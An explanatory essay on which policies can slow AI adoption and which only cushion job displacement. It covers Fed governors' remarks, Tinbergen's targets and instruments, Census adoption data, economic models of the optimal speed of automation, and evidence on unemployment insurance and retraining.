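# Which policies can slow AI adoption, and which only soften its effects

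## What does it mean for an institution to hold the wrong lever?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. Congress has given it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and it pursues both mainly by raising and lowering short-term interest rates. Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly through American workplaces since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and officials have begun to ask what the Fed should do if AI puts large numbers of people out of work. Two members of the Fed's Board of Governors addressed this question in February 2026. Both thought that interest rates might do little to reduce such unemployment and that the response would have to come mainly from other policies.

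Many of the bodies that governments would rely on can soften the effects of AI adoption but can't slow it. A training agency, for example, can help a dismissed clerk find another job, but it has no say over how many clerks lose their jobs this year. A smaller set of policies might change the speed of adoption, including taxes on automation, government purchasing rules, liability law, controls on computing power, and permits.

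### Why interest rates may not help

A central bank fights ordinary unemployment by encouraging spending. When it cuts interest rates, borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms buy more, and firms hire people to fill the orders. This works in a recession because the economy has slack, meaning idle workers and machines that could produce more without much pressure on prices.

Governor Lisa Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, described a case in which this mechanism fails. Suppose AI lets firms produce more with fewer people. Output stays strong because the firms that use AI sell at least as much as before, but unemployment rises as people whose tasks AI has taken over look for other work. Total spending already matches what the economy can produce, so this unemployment may not be a sign of weak demand the way it is in a recession. A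 rate cut would add more spending. Much of it would reach firms that need skills the newly unemployed do not have, and those firms would bid up wages and prices. The Fed would then have to trade off unemployment against inflation. Cook thought education, workforce and other non-monetary policies might suit the problem better.

The argument depends on demand keeping up with the economy's growing capacity. If AI raised what firms could produce faster than spending grew, prices would come under downward pressure and the Fed could cut rates safely. Cook saw reasons to expect strong demand for the time being, because companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past twenty years. This investment may have pushed up the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy runs at full employment with stable inflation. She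 acknowledged that the neutral rate could fall again later, once the productivity gains fully arrive or if more income goes to people who are already well off.

The investment boom also suggests that raising interest rates is a poor way to slow AI. Expensive credit has not visibly slowed it so far, even though the technology needs so much capital. A rate rise steep enough to stop data centre construction would probably reduce house-building and car sales well before that.

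A week before Cook spoke, Governor Michael Barr distinguished cyclical from structural job loss in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). A hotel that lays off its booking staff because fewer people are travelling will want them back when travel recovers, and lower interest rates can speed that recovery. If the hotel lays them off because software now takes the bookings, a recovery won't bring those jobs back. In Barr's account, monetary policy can address the business cycle but not the structural factors that determine long-run employment. A large and lasting loss of demand for many kinds of work could mean higher unemployment even in a healthy economy.

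Barr also warned that officials may be unable to tell in real time whether job losses are structural or cyclical. Some parts of the labour market may be changing permanently while others are only slow. If the Fed mistakes structural losses for cyclical ones, it cuts rates and causes inflation. If it makes the opposite mistake, it leaves rates alone and people stay out of work unnecessarily.

The speed of AI adoption is a recurring theme in Barr's speech. He described three possible futures. In the first, adoption is gradual, unemployment rises somewhat, and many workers retrain. In the second, a "jobless boom," adoption is very rapid and layoffs soar. AI transforms the economy in both. In the third, AI stalls and the main risk moves to the financial system. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption better, and he expected disruption to be painful but relatively short. Neither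 governor proposed slowing the technology.

### Targets and instruments

The economist Jan Tinbergen described a general form of this problem in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). He argued that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. A target is a number that policymakers want to reach, such as 2% inflation, and an instrument is something they can set directly, such as an interest rate. Each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown, and two equations with one unknown usually have no solution.

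Some invented numbers make the point. Say the Fed wants unemployment at 4% and inflation at 2%, and each percentage point that it cuts from its interest rate lowers unemployment by half a point and raises inflation by a quarter of a point. In an ordinary slump, with unemployment at 5% and inflation at 1.5%, a two-point cut puts both right. That is partly luck, because the two gaps happen to call for the same cut. Now let AI push unemployment to 5% while inflation already sits at 2%. Writing c for the size of the cut:

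unemployment = 5 − 0.5c

inflation = 2 + 0.25c

If the Fed cuts rates by two points, unemployment falls to 4% but inflation rises to 2.5%. If it doesn't cut, inflation stays on target but unemployment stays a point too high, and any cut in between misses both targets. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that extra spending helps people displaced by AI as much as it helps people who lose their jobs in a slump. If each one-point cut lowered unemployment by only a quarter of a point, the Fed would have to cut by four points, and inflation would rise to 3%.

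A second policy could lower unemployment by s points without affecting inflation, perhaps by moving displaced workers into vacancies or slowing the rate at which they lose their jobs. Unemployment then becomes 5 − 0.5c − s, and the government reaches both targets by setting s at 1 and leaving interest rates alone. The second policy has to be independent of the first. A tax rebate that worked by raising everybody's spending would lower unemployment and raise inflation in much the same proportion as a rate cut does, so the government still couldn't reach both targets.

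Tinbergen's rule gives the number of instruments needed. In 1962 Robert Mundell, a Canadian economist, worked out who should use which. Under his assignment principle, each instrument goes to the target that it affects most, relative to its effect on the other targets. Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate, whose central bank and treasury each pursued one goal without much coordination. With the right pairing of instruments and goals, each could respond only to its own goal and the economy would settle at both. Reversing the pairing meant that each body's corrections made the other's problem worse, and the economy drifted away from both goals. In the invented example, interest rates should be assigned to inflation, because the second policy does not affect inflation at all.

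An institution holds the wrong lever when others expect it to control an outcome that its instrument barely affects, or can affect only by sacrificing an outcome that the instrument suits better. Using the instrument more skilfully does not help much. Support programmes have the same problem if a government wants to control both the speed of job loss and the hardship that follows, because unemployment benefits act mostly on the hardship.

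Tinbergen's count, however, assumes that policymakers know what each instrument does. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that when they are unsure, they can do better by using several instruments, even for a single target, and relying less on each. The effects of most policies on the speed of AI adoption are very uncertain, so there is a case for having more instruments than Tinbergen's count requires.

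### Where policy can act

Several steps lead to the loss of a job to AI. Development is building more capable AI models. Deployment is putting an AI system into use, whether its maker or a customer does so. Adoption is the share of firms, tasks or people that use the technology, and economists call its growth diffusion. Displacement is a worker's loss of a job or task to a machine. The worker usually loses income as a result, unless they soon find work that pays as well.

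Teddy Tawil points out in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) that expecting mass unemployment requires three separate premises: that AI becomes able to do most white-collar tasks, that employers adopt it quickly and dismiss people, and that too few new jobs appear. None of these guarantees the next. AI's abilities can improve much faster than employers adopt it. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Over roughly the same months, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 19% to 25%.

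A pacing lever is a policy that changes how fast AI is deployed or how fast it displaces workers. For example, requiring companies to get a licence before their software can prescribe medicines affects deployment, while charging employers for each dismissal affects displacement. Limits on AI development are also pacing levers to the extent that they delay later deployment. A cushioning lever reduces the harm of displacement but largely doesn't change its speed. Unemployment insurance is the standard example and retraining is another, though how much either can help displaced workers is disputed.

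Some policies both pace displacement and cushion its effects. Under a retention credit, the government pays an employer for each worker it keeps. (Congress created one in 2020 for businesses hurt by the pandemic.) Suppose an AI system would save a firm $10,000 a year for each worker it replaced, and the credit is worth $12,000. The firm can install the system and still come out ahead by keeping its staff, perhaps on other tasks. Workers keep their wages, which is cushioning, and displacement slows, which is pacing. The incentive to dismiss people returns when the credit expires, so the government is paying for a delay, and part of the money goes to firms that would have kept their workers anyway. American unemployment insurance also does both, but more mildly. The benefit cushions workers who lose their jobs, and states charge higher insurance taxes to employers whose former workers draw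 more of it, which makes layoffs slightly more expensive.

Softening the effects of AI adoption can also make it harder to slow. Denmark combines generous unemployment support with rules that make it fairly easy to dismiss people. A country that copied this arrangement might protect its workers well but see them displaced faster, because employers and unions would have less reason to resist job losses.

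A different grouping appears in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report that the Washington think tank published in June. It has four parts:

- Brakes slow the automation of jobs. Illinois, for instance, passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
- Steers influence what employers and workers choose. New York legislators have proposed to tax companies that replace workers, or to withhold subsidies from them, and a government could recruit more people into nursing and the building trades.
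- Buffers reduce hardship, through unemployment insurance or a right to retraining.
- Shifts change the place of paid work itself, with a shorter working week or a public fund that owns part of the wealth AI creates.

Buffers are the same as cushioning levers. Steers differ in their effects. The New York tax would slow displacement if it worked, while recruiting nurses would raise adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can move into new work in a year. Most of the shifts concern who gains from AI and don't directly affect its speed.

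Brakes are pacing levers, but Brookings means them to slow the automation of labour "even as AI adoption expands". For example, the human-in-the-loop law that California passed in 2024 requires human judgement where algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for a treatment. An insurer under such a rule can still have AI sort the claims, as long as a person decides. It counts as an adopter in the statistics and still employs the reviewer. A brake can therefore succeed without affecting the adoption figures, and anyone who judged it by those figures would wrongly call it a failure.

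Brookings argues for using all four types together. Tinbergen's rule supports this only insofar as the policies work as separate instruments. Ten training programmes that all help people after they lose their jobs are close to being one instrument, even if different agencies run them.

### How fast AI is spreading

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the thing early. Growth picks up as others see it work and as suppliers make it cheaper and easier to use, then slows when the firms still without it are those that have little use for it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

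A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, m is the date at which adoption reaches half of K, r sets how steep the climb is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The curve is steepest at m, where adoption grows by rK/4 a year. With a ceiling of 80% and an r of 0.44, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ten years, and growth peaks at almost nine percentage points a year. Halving r stretches the climb to twenty years and lowers the peak to about four and a half points a year.

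A pacing lever on deployment lowers the growth rate r, delays the midpoint m or, if it forbids some uses, lowers the ceiling K. A brake like California's doesn't change the adoption curve but reduces the number of jobs lost for each point of adoption. Cushioning levers change neither the curve nor the number of jobs lost per point. Both curves in the example end at 80%, so the case for the slower one depends on what happens when displacement exceeds adjustment capacity.

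The main official source on firms' AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Alex Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the reported share. Under the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. It was 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, after another wording change, which Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces to an executive order renaming the technology.

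Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages of six surveys, ending in early October, put use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. The share of employment at firms that use AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

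Other measures are even higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure comes from business spending records held by Ramp, whose customers may not resemble American business as a whole, and it leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms were using AI. The Census series is the safest guide to change over time, as long as figures from before and after its November 2025 break are not compared.

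Workers report more use than firms do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that 33.3% of employed adults used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024, and 45.2% did in the second quarter of 2026. Much of this use is light. The same survey implies that people spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI in May 2026, according to Joseph Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026).

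It is hard to say where this places the United States on the S-curve. If the ceiling is 100% of firms, the Census readings for November 2025 and October 2026 imply a midpoint around the end of 2028, with growth speeding up until then to nearly 13 percentage points a year. If the ceiling is 50%, adoption has just reached the midpoint and growth will slow from here. Two readings less than a year apart are not enough to determine which ceiling is right, and the answer matters to a government deciding whether it needs a pacing lever.

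Displacement lags well behind adoption. In a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, Tabarrok notes, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months, while 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it. Because these are shares of firms, not jobs, heavy cuts at a few very large employers would barely affect them. Firms also might not count jobs they never advertised. The signs of harm are clearest among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years, though nine in ten had seen no effect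 over the previous three.

Brookings attributes the delay mostly to friction inside organisations, which have to rearrange work before AI can take over much of it, and attributes little of it to labour regulation or workers' bargaining power. One of the main disputes Tawil describes is how long that friction will last. One camp expects it to last for decades, while the other thinks competition from firms built around AI could wear it down within a few years.

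## Does the speed of adoption matter if the end point is the same?

Even if AI will eventually take over the same amount of work whatever governments do, the speed of adoption matters when only so many displaced workers can move into new work each year. In the model in *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), workers can keep moving into new jobs if displacement is slow, but if it exceeds that limit, a backlog builds up and some of the people waiting give up on work altogether. Without such a limit, slowing adoption would only delay the same job losses by a few years, and everyone would go without the extra output in the meantime.

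### A queue for new work

In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of the tasks that people now do. Adoption starts at 10% of that total and then follows a logistic curve. The share of the workforce that loses its work each year is

displacement = 0.35 × r × a × (1 − a)

where a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened and r is the steepness of the curve, as before. At the midpoint, displacement peaks at 0.35r/4.

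Levy Yeyati compared two values of r, the speed of adoption. With r at 0.30, going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years, and displacement peaks at 2.625% of the workforce a year. With r at 1, it takes 4.4 years and the peak is 8.75%. In both cases, 31.5% of the workforce eventually loses its work. If every American firm eventually uses AI, the Census readings imply an r of about 0.5, between the two values, but displacement has so far lagged well behind adoption.

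Displaced workers need training places, instructors, credentials and time, and an economy can't add these overnight. Levy Yeyati therefore put a ceiling, Z, on the number of people who can complete the move into new work in a year:

completed moves = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue. When the queue is short, people get through it at a rate of 1.26 a year, an average wait of nine and a half months. As the queue grows, the number who get through each year approaches a limit, Z, and each person waits longer. The main case sets Z at 2.625% of the workforce, the same as the slow path's peak. If the queue stayed at 2% of the workforce, the average wait would be about 15 months. At 10%, it would be almost four years.

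Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, perhaps by claiming disability insurance or retiring early, and they take it if it looks better than staying. Staying is less attractive when the queue is long, or when many retrained people enter the same occupations at once and push down wages there.

On the slow path, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26.0% on the fast path. These are about 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce.

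Only the 26.0% is a result, because Levy Yeyati chose the rule for leaving the labour force so that the slow path would reproduce 8.0%, a figure he derived from a January 2024 government survey of 1,425 displaced workers. The survey recorded people's status at one point in time, so some of those outside the labour force may have gone back to work later. He took the strength of workers' response to a worse outlook from American research on unemployment insurance after 2007, in which ten extra weeks of benefits slightly reduced the number of long-term unemployed people who stopped looking for work.

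Capacity matters about as much as speed. If capacity, Z, is half as large, 24.4% of displaced workers leave even on the slow path, nearly as many as on the fast path in the main case. Nobody has measured Z, so Levy Yeyati could only try a range of values. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year, while 2.625% of the American workforce is more than four million people. But the true capacity must be far above 37,119, because most people who lose a job find another without that programme.

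Employers have little reason to consider the queue when they decide to automate. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs society the equivalent of 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 of this. The other 1.29 falls on other people who need the same training places and advisers. Economists call such a cost an externality: a decision imposes it on others and the decision-maker does not pay it. If the same worker lost the job five years later, the cost to others would be only 0.46 years of earnings. Discounting explains some of that drop, but most of it comes from the shorter queue. A firm that gains slightly by automating now will therefore do so even when society would be better off if it waited. (Firms can also hurt one another by laying off each other's customers, a separate externality that bears mainly on automation taxes.)

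### When the faster path pays

The fast path also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Automation is half complete after about two years, compared with seven on the slow path. Levy Yeyati calculated how large the eventual gain in output per worker would have to be for these earlier benefits to outweigh the extra waiting and the extra departures from the labour force.

The gain has to reach 12.0% if only market output counts, or 7.2% if the free time of people who stop working also has some value. The 12.0% consists of 8.1 points for departures and 3.8 points for time spent retraining and searching for work (the figures are rounded). For the lower threshold, Levy Yeyati used an experiment in which job applicants valued time off at 58% of what they could have earned. Only 42% of the earnings lost through departures then count as a loss, which reduces the 8.1 points to 3.4 and the total to 7.2%.

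The answer varies with capacity:

| Yearly capacity (% of workforce) | Gain needed, counting free time | Gain needed, market output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 (main case) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Levy Yeyati compared these thresholds with two scenarios that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2024. AI adds about 0.4% a year to productivity in one and 0.9% in the other, or 4.07% and 9.37% over ten years. If free time counts, the higher figure justifies the fast path at every level of capacity. This includes the main case, where the fast path more than triples the number of people who leave work for good. If only market output counts, the fast path is worse in the main case, because 9.37% falls short of the 12.0% threshold. The lower OECD figure justifies the fast path only when capacity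 is twice that of the main case and free time counts. A third estimate of 1.4%, based on the hours that workers report, never justifies it.

The thresholds fall again at the bottom of the table because so many people leave even on the slow path that faster adoption adds fewer departures. Slowing adoption from the fast path to the slow one therefore helps most where capacity is moderately short. Where there is almost no capacity, even the 14.6-year path is too fast.

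The main result depends most on two assumptions: the value of free time and the share of tasks that AI eventually takes over. If free time is worth 30% of earnings, the threshold rises from 7.2% to 9.5%, and the higher OECD figure is just below it. If free time is worth 72%, the threshold falls to 6.1%. The threshold is 3.8% if AI takes over 25% of tasks and 9.9% if it takes over 45%, but more automation should also bring a larger productivity gain. Scaling the OECD figures in proportion leaves the higher one above the threshold in both cases and the lower one below it. Levy Yeyati's other checks, including a different formula for the queue and a capacity that grows by 5% a year, leave the threshold between 6.5% and 8.0%.

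*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), the first version of the work, concluded in February that there was a single best speed of adoption and that the market would exceed it. The November version compares pairs of speeds and makes no such claim. The February version also argued that an economy with more training capacity can handle faster adoption, because it can move more people each year. This is consistent with the table above, where doubling capacity cuts the required gain by more than half. Better retraining could then achieve some of what slowing adoption would, if governments know how to provide it.

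### Workers who cannot borrow or move

A queue is one reason to prefer a slower path. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give another, based on the finances of displaced workers. Someone whose occupation is being automated earns less for a few years, then recovers part of the loss by moving to another occupation. It would make sense to borrow against that later income, but few lenders will lend to a person between jobs. A dollar this year is therefore worth much more to the worker than a dollar in ten years.

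A firm discounts future profits at the market interest rate and doesn't share displaced workers' urgent need for money. It invests in automation that pays off over many years, even though the lower wages hurt workers most in the first few. Slowing automation raises workers' incomes in those early years, when they are shortest of money. Beraja and Zorzi call this a gain in efficiency, which holds even if the government doesn't care about inequality. The gain would disappear if the government could give displaced workers enough money to carry them through the transition.

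Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation investment that extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

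The overall gain is small, at 0.20%. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put it at 4%. Both versions favour slower automation, but the estimate changed so much between drafts that it is a weak basis for deciding how much slower. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when wages in the two groups of occupations diverged faster than they had since 1980, which would be relevant if AI displaced people more quickly than earlier machines did.

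They also estimate that giving workers in automated occupations the same benefit through wage supplements would cost the government about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in all. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the existing programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. Wage supplements could in principle replace a policy that slows adoption here, but no government has come close to spending that much on such support.

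Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, argued for a temporary tax on automation on the grounds of fairness between workers. When a machine can do a job more cheaply, the wage for that job falls, and people leave the occupation only gradually. The tax holds up their wages while they leave. A small tax costs society little, because it only discourages automation that was barely worth doing, and it helps the people who have lost the most. In the paper's model, the best tax on the automation of American routine jobs was 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, fading afterwards. If the government could identify the workers who lost out and pay them directly, there would be no reason to tax the machine.

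Workers move to new jobs far more slowly in the two models than in Levy Yeyati's. Lehr and Restrepo inferred from wage data that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs could move to better-placed work each year, which would leave half still stuck after 25 years. In Levy Yeyati's model, a worker with nobody ahead in the queue gets through in under ten months. But the figures describe different people. Levy Yeyati's comes from workers who had lost a job and enrolled in training. Lehr and Restrepo's covers everybody in a declining occupation, including those who kept their jobs on falling pay, whom a government would miss if it counted only layoffs.

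Lehr and Restrepo also examined Colombia's trade reform, which began in 1990 and cut the country's effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years. Under the best policy in their model, tariffs would still have been at a quarter of their starting level after ten years. Colombia's speed would have made sense only if workers could change industries at a rate of about 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

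Nobody has watched the same technology arrive at two different speeds, so every estimate of the gain from going slower comes from a calibrated model. Researchers have observed that displacement can hurt for a long time. Lehr and Restrepo drew on two such findings:

- Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had seen their wages fall 16% by 2007, relative to similar workers in other occupations.
- Workers in industries that faced Chinese competition lost a total of half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007, relative to workers in other industries.

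These losses show that adjustment is slow, but not how much smaller they would have been with more time. The automation of routine jobs was already fairly gradual.

### What delay costs

Delay also has an economic cost, which nearly everyone bears. In Levy Yeyati's model, the slow path gives up the equivalent of about four and a half years of the full productivity gain, after discounting future years at 4%. That is 42% of one year's output using the OECD's higher estimate of the gain, or 18% using the lower one. The extra costs of the fast path are 54% of a year's output, or 32% if free time counts.

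The OECD figures may also be too low for a technology that replaces this much labour. Wages make up 60% of output in the model, and AI takes over the work of 31.5% of the workforce, so the wages for that work equal about 19% of output. As a rough guide, AI would have to do the work for 38% less than people cost to raise productivity by 7.2%, and for 63% less to raise it by 12.0%. If it did the work for a tenth of the cost, the gain would be about 17% and the fast path would be better on both measures. Anyone who expects AI to be both capable and very cheap therefore has a good reason to want it sooner.

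To reach that conclusion, Levy Yeyati counted a dollar of gain equally whoever received it, so a shareholder's profit can cancel out a displaced clerk's lost career. Other simplifications may understate the harm of delay. The calculation treats the productivity gain as a single increase, but if AI also sped up research and raised growth for years afterwards, each year of delay would sacrifice more output. And some benefits, such as a treatment that reaches a patient in time, barely register in output per worker.

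Lehr and Restrepo also found that slower technological progress would not have helped, even though slower use of the technology would. A tax on using a machine raises money that the government can hand out. If inventors take longer to improve the machine instead, workers get the same extra time to adjust, but society has worse machines and the government raises no revenue. In their model, faster progress always makes society better off if the right temporary tax is in place. On this reasoning, a government worried about displacement should slow deployment and leave development alone. It should also check first that adoption isn't already too slow. Firms that try out a new technology teach their competitors how to use it and get nothing in return, which can justify subsidising adoption. Lehr and Restrepo leave this effect out, and say that their tax should be read as an addition to any such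 subsidy.

### Waiting to learn about harms

Governments can anticipate job loss, but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, were concerned with harms that nobody has discovered yet and that may be impossible to undo. They gave the example of secondary schools that come to rely on chatbots. If students later turned out to be learning less, the schools might not be able to go back.

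In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely. Society should therefore start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and extend adoption as its confidence grows. Under most conditions, adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. Firms adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage.

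The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), gives a numerical example that assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years to appear on average. The damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

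There are two reasons for the counterintuitive conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, when a technology grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may not accept the second reason.

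These timetables depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. They described the work as a first attempt and advised caution about its conclusions. It supports gradual adoption where harms may be irreversible, but a government can't use it to decide whether adoption should take five years or fifty.

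The case for delay also depends on how society learns about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns whether the technology is dangerous just by waiting, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that that case can reverse if people discover harms only by using the technology.

Suppose, for example, that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a cautious regulator would keep it off the market. But a year of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and a year of waiting does not. If it is harmful, the regulator withdraws it and the second year is worth nothing. If it is safe, which has a 70% chance, the second year is worth 1. The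 expected total over both years is therefore −0.2 + 0.7, or 0.5, and the regulator should allow the technology straight away.

Suppose the regulator can't withdraw the technology. The second year is also worth −0.2, so the total is −0.4 and full adoption is a mistake. Gans found that learning through use has more moderate effects in this case. A regulator who expects the technology to do more good than harm should hold back a little at first, while one who is mildly pessimistic should allow some use in order to learn.

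Job loss fits this last case best. Gans pointed out that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of a technology but not those that appear only when many people and firms respond to it. A test can show that software handles insurance claims as well as a clerk does, but not how long a thousand clerks will take to find other work, because that depends on how many other employers are cutting jobs at the same time. Governments would therefore learn little about displacement from a long pause, although it might give them time to expand training. But the harm is also hard to reverse, because by the time an insurer removes the software, some of the clerks will have retired or gone onto disability benefits, and in Levy Yeyati's model they never return to work.

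This points towards adoption in stages. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that harms come to light while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the regulator first decide whether to allow a system onto the market at once or test it in a limited trial (a sandbox). After a trial, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it.

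A trial to measure displacement would have to be fairly large. A single firm could find out how many of its own tasks AI can take over, but workers end up queuing for new jobs only when many employers in the same area or industry automate at the same time.

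## How far can support for displaced workers go?

Support for displaced workers can replace some of their lost income or help them find new work sooner. If it were good enough at helping them find work, the workforce would be better able to adjust to AI, and governments would have less reason to slow its adoption. The United States has tried both kinds of support for decades, and researchers have carefully tested several of the programmes.

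### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance usually pays laid-off Americans about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) say in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that it suits job losses from AI because it already exists and nobody has to work out whether AI caused the layoff. But it leaves out many gig and informal workers, and six months may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation.

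Longer unemployment benefits might discourage people from looking for work. This is hard to test, because states extend benefits when unemployment is already high. In 2019 the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis avoided this problem by studying what happened later in states that had extended benefits only because early official figures overstated their unemployment. This let them separate the effect of the extensions from the effect of a weak economy. They estimated that the extensions after 2008, from 26 weeks to as many as 99, raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

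Jobs were scarce in those years, so searching harder would not have helped many people. If AI displaced workers while other employers were still hiring, long-lasting benefits could delay their return to work more than they did then.

States' ability to deliver benefits is a more immediate limit. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, notes in its *Economic Policy Framework* that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic these systems could not handle the volume of claims, and states took months to pay emergency extensions and sent out billions of dollars in error.

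Edwards (2026) thinks the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme is health insurance. Many Americans get it through their employer. If they lose their job, they can keep the same cover only by paying both their own and the employer's share of the premium, out of a benefit worth half their old wage.

### Retraining

The best American evidence on retraining comes from an experiment that the Department of Labor launched in 2008, when the Workforce Investment Act governed federal job programmes. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, the final report, describes the design. Researchers chose 28 local areas at random and enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers, most of them in 2012. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

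- The first could use only the basic services open to everybody at a public job centre.
- The second could also get one-to-one help from staff, such as career planning.
- The third could get all of this and apply for federally funded training.

Help from staff raised earnings over the follow-up period by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7–20% depending on the data source, according to findings published with a companion report by D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015). Offering training as well did not raise earnings or employment further during Mathematica's 30-month follow-up.

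The experiment tested the effect of offering training rather than the effect of training itself. Some people in the third group never enrolled, and people in the other two could find courses elsewhere. A typical trainee finished about eight months into the study, which left less than two years for any benefit to appear. The result is therefore a better guide to what a government would achieve by expanding the existing system than to what a good course does for someone who completes it. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* treated the study's 15-month results as one more failure in a series going back decades. That is a reasonable reading of the training results, but the successful one-to-one help came from staff in the same federal programmes.

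Some training does work. Dynan and colleagues cite a review that found large and lasting earnings gains from programmes that prepare people for industries with strong local demand. These programmes screen applicants before admitting them and train them for jobs that employers are trying to fill. Both features probably help explain the gains, but they also make the success hard to repeat for millions of people at once, especially if AI is reducing the number of vacancies.

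### Trade adjustment assistance

Congress has already tried supporting workers displaced by imports. Trade adjustment assistance, which it created in 1962, gave them longer unemployment benefits and free training. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) tells its history. For more than six years the government approved no applications. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, approvals grew to nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%. The programme lapsed in 2022.

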